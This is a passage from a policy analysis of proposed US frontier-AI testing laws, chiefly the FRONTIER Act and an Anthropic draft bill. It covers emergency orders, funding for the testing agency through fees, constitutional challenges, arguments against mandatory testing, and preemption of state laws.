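No judge could review the evidence for the order until it became final, so the developer could wait 45 days for a court hearing, longer than the 19 days Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5. A federal judge's temporary restraining order normally expires after 14 days if it was issued without notice to the other side. Congress could let Commerce act just as quickly but give the developer a court hearing within two weeks.

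Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from officials improvising with other laws for that purpose. But the Commerce Department could still try to justify a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June as protection against foreign spies.

A person who willfully violated an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years. After 14 days at the maximum civil penalty of $10 million a day, a company would owe $140 million, more than the $139 million computing cost of the example training run. By comparison, H.R. 7688, the bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act, would raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000.

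Anthropic's draft has similar thresholds for harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The main difference is that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of releasing it.

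Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, since Commerce cut off two of its models within hours on a doubtful reading of export law. But a court case takes days at best, and a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The government needs to be able to act before a hearing, at least for open releases. A judge can restore access to a model that officials wrongly suspended, though the company may lose customers in the meantime.

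The draft is also weaker on evaluators because it would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available." Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other areas, including company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automating AI research.

### Who would pay

The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its 2026 ceiling. The center could also charge fees to private auditors and large developers, and pay critical experts more than the usual federal scale allows. The FRONTIER Act includes none of these provisions, perhaps because its sponsors expected to deal with CAISI's funding in Obernolte's separate bill, which the House Science Committee approved in June. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary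 180 days to write three sets of rules but would not fund any staff to write them.

Using private verifiers would move much of the cost to developers, but Commerce would still need staff who could assess the verifiers, read their reports and defend a halt in court.

Even the $100 million would only be permission to appropriate money later. If Congress had enacted the June draft on 1 October 2026, the stopgap funding law would still have funded CAISI at its 2026 rate until 11 December. CAISI would have received about $2.0 million for those 72 days, rather than the $19.7 million it would have received at $100 million a year. Appropriators could then have given it $10 million again for the full year. CAISI would have had to license auditors and read their reports with enough money for about 40 people.

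Fees are the main alternative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, had a budget of about $944 million in fiscal 2025 and by law recovers nearly all of it from the industry, apart from some excluded activities. It charged most applicants $318 per hour of staff time. It also charged an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating power reactor.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets nearly half its budget from fees. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application that required clinical data. Congress introduced drug fees in 1992 because reviews were slow, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers and speed up reviews.

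Frontier developers could easily afford similar fees. If five companies shared a $100 million annual bill equally, each would pay $20 million. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion spending test would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its share would be 0.6% of that. If the agency instead charged the FDA's rate per application, it would need about 21 submissions a year to raise the same amount. An annual fee would provide steadier revenue, because the total would not fall when developers released fewer models.

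So few companies would pay the fees that losing one would greatly reduce the testing agency's budget, and officials might hesitate to take a step that could put a company out of business. The drug industry also negotiates with the FDA over performance goals each time Congress renews the fees, usually every five years. Congress can reduce this pressure by setting fees by formula and funding part of the budget through appropriations.

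Fees don't usually free an agency from the appropriations process either. The FDA can collect and spend drug fees only to the extent that an appropriations act allows. During the 43-day funding lapse in 2025, it used fees left over from earlier years to keep reviewing existing applications, but it could not accept new ones that required a fee. If AI testing were funded the same way and no model could go on sale without a review, a budget dispute in Congress could stop every frontier release in the country.

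Congress could avoid this by giving the agency standing permission to spend its fees. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an even more independent arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. Standing permission would, however, take away appropriators' easiest way to restrain an agency that abused its power.

### Constitutional limits on Congress

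A clear statute would remove the objection that the president lacked authority, but developers could still argue that the statute itself violated the Constitution.

They would probably argue first that the law compels speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Opinions get more protection. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made online companies assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material.

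A developer could compare that report to a published plan on catastrophic risk. The government would answer that testers can measure whether a model can help someone complete a step in making a pathogen. That answer works well for a duty to hand over test results, but less well for a duty to explain which risks the company considers acceptable.

A ban on releasing a model raises the issue of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A Ninth Circuit panel applied similar rules to export licenses for encryption code in 1999, although the court later withdrew that opinion. If releasing a model is speech, Anthropic's draft would satisfy *Freedman* more easily than the FRONTIER Act, under which a court cannot weigh the evidence for 45 days. The act does let a developer go to court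 immediately to argue that section 8 itself is unconstitutional.

The government would reply that it wants to stop what a model does, not what it expresses. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York accepted a similar argument when it upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs. The court treated the code as speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the code did. This reasoning fits a model that breaks into computers better than one that is dangerous because of the instructions it writes.

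Demands for records raise issues under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same weakness. It gives a developer no way to challenge a demand for its weights before facing a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that lets the developer ask a judge to narrow the demand before any fine begins.

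The same bill has no clause on trade secrets. Existing law would fill part of the gap by making it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets without authority. The Constitution could also require the government to compensate companies. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that a pesticide company had given the government. The Court held that disclosing or using trade secrets could be a taking of property if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted them. But if the law already gave notice that officials might use the data, the company had accepted that risk in exchange for the right to sell its product. A testing law should therefore specify from the start who may see a model's weights and what they may do with them. It should also fund secure storage, because compensation would not undo a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

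The FRONTIER Act would have the Attorney General sue in court to collect civil penalties, which avoids a problem raised by *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a company facing civil penalties for securities fraud was entitled to a jury, so the agency could not impose them in its own hearings. None of these objections makes a testing law impossible, but a law that only required companies to submit test results confidentially would be considerably safer from legal challenge than one that banned releases.

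### The case against a mandate

Opponents' most practical objection is that mandatory testing could delay useful models. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and one that speeds up medical research may help patients. If reviewers are slow or too cautious, the public loses those benefits and can't easily see what it has lost.

Supporters can reply that officials could review a model while the developer finished its own tests, and that hospitals and banks could have early access, as they can under Trump's framework. A fixed deadline would limit the remaining delay. This is a good answer if the agency has enough staff, but CAISI at its present size would probably miss the deadline or approve models without much scrutiny.

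Competition with China makes delay riskier. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 put the Chinese model about four months behind the American frontier in cyber capabilities. A 30-day wait before release would use up about a quarter of such a lead. Chinese developers could also publish weights abroad without American testing, and Americans could download them.

The comparison exaggerates the harm, because the wait would delay sales but not research. The American company could keep training its next model and use the current one internally. Strong security requirements could protect the lead, since a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. Still, the objection is serious if the review is long or developers must repeat it for every small update.

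The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make their own competitiveness argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan says a single national standard would protect the public without slowing innovation. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone.

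Critics also expect large developers to capture the system. A company that pays its own verifier can favor one that finds few problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks that sold them. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or approved unsafe models, and would have the Government Accountability Office report on the market every year. Having Commerce assign verifiers would protect better against capture, but the bill lets developers choose their own.

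Others worry more about officials abusing the power for political reasons. The Commerce Secretary who sent Anthropic the June letter would also issue the emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and notice to Congress within three days, which is more than the law required in June. On this point a statute looks better than the current arrangement, where officials can pressure a company privately and nobody has to disclose it.

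### State laws and federal preemption

California's law on safety plans and incident reports is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California gives large frontier developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. Neither state tests models before release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as examples of the kind the FRONTIER Act would override.

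Congress can preempt these laws, as Trump asked in his December 2025 order. The June draft would have overridden for three years any state law specifically targeting AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could cover all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act would preempt only state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risks, but its preemption has no expiry date. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive federal incident reports and sue developers for violations.

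Anthropic's draft would preempt roughly the same state laws. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough."

A developer sells the same model in every state, so federal preemption would avoid fifty different audits that would cost a great deal without making the model much safer. But it would also keep states from strengthening their own laws, which they can do in months, while Congress has not yet passed such a law. Replacing state duties with federal ones is fair if the federal duties are at least as strong and officials can enforce them.

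The FRONTIER Act gets the timing of that exchange wrong. Its ban on state laws would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. They would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. If Commerce had no money to issue licenses, the verifier requirement would never take effect. California could try to keep enforcing its law by pointing out that the bill overrides only "new substantive obligations," but the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to override existing laws too. Congress could close the gap by preempting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect.
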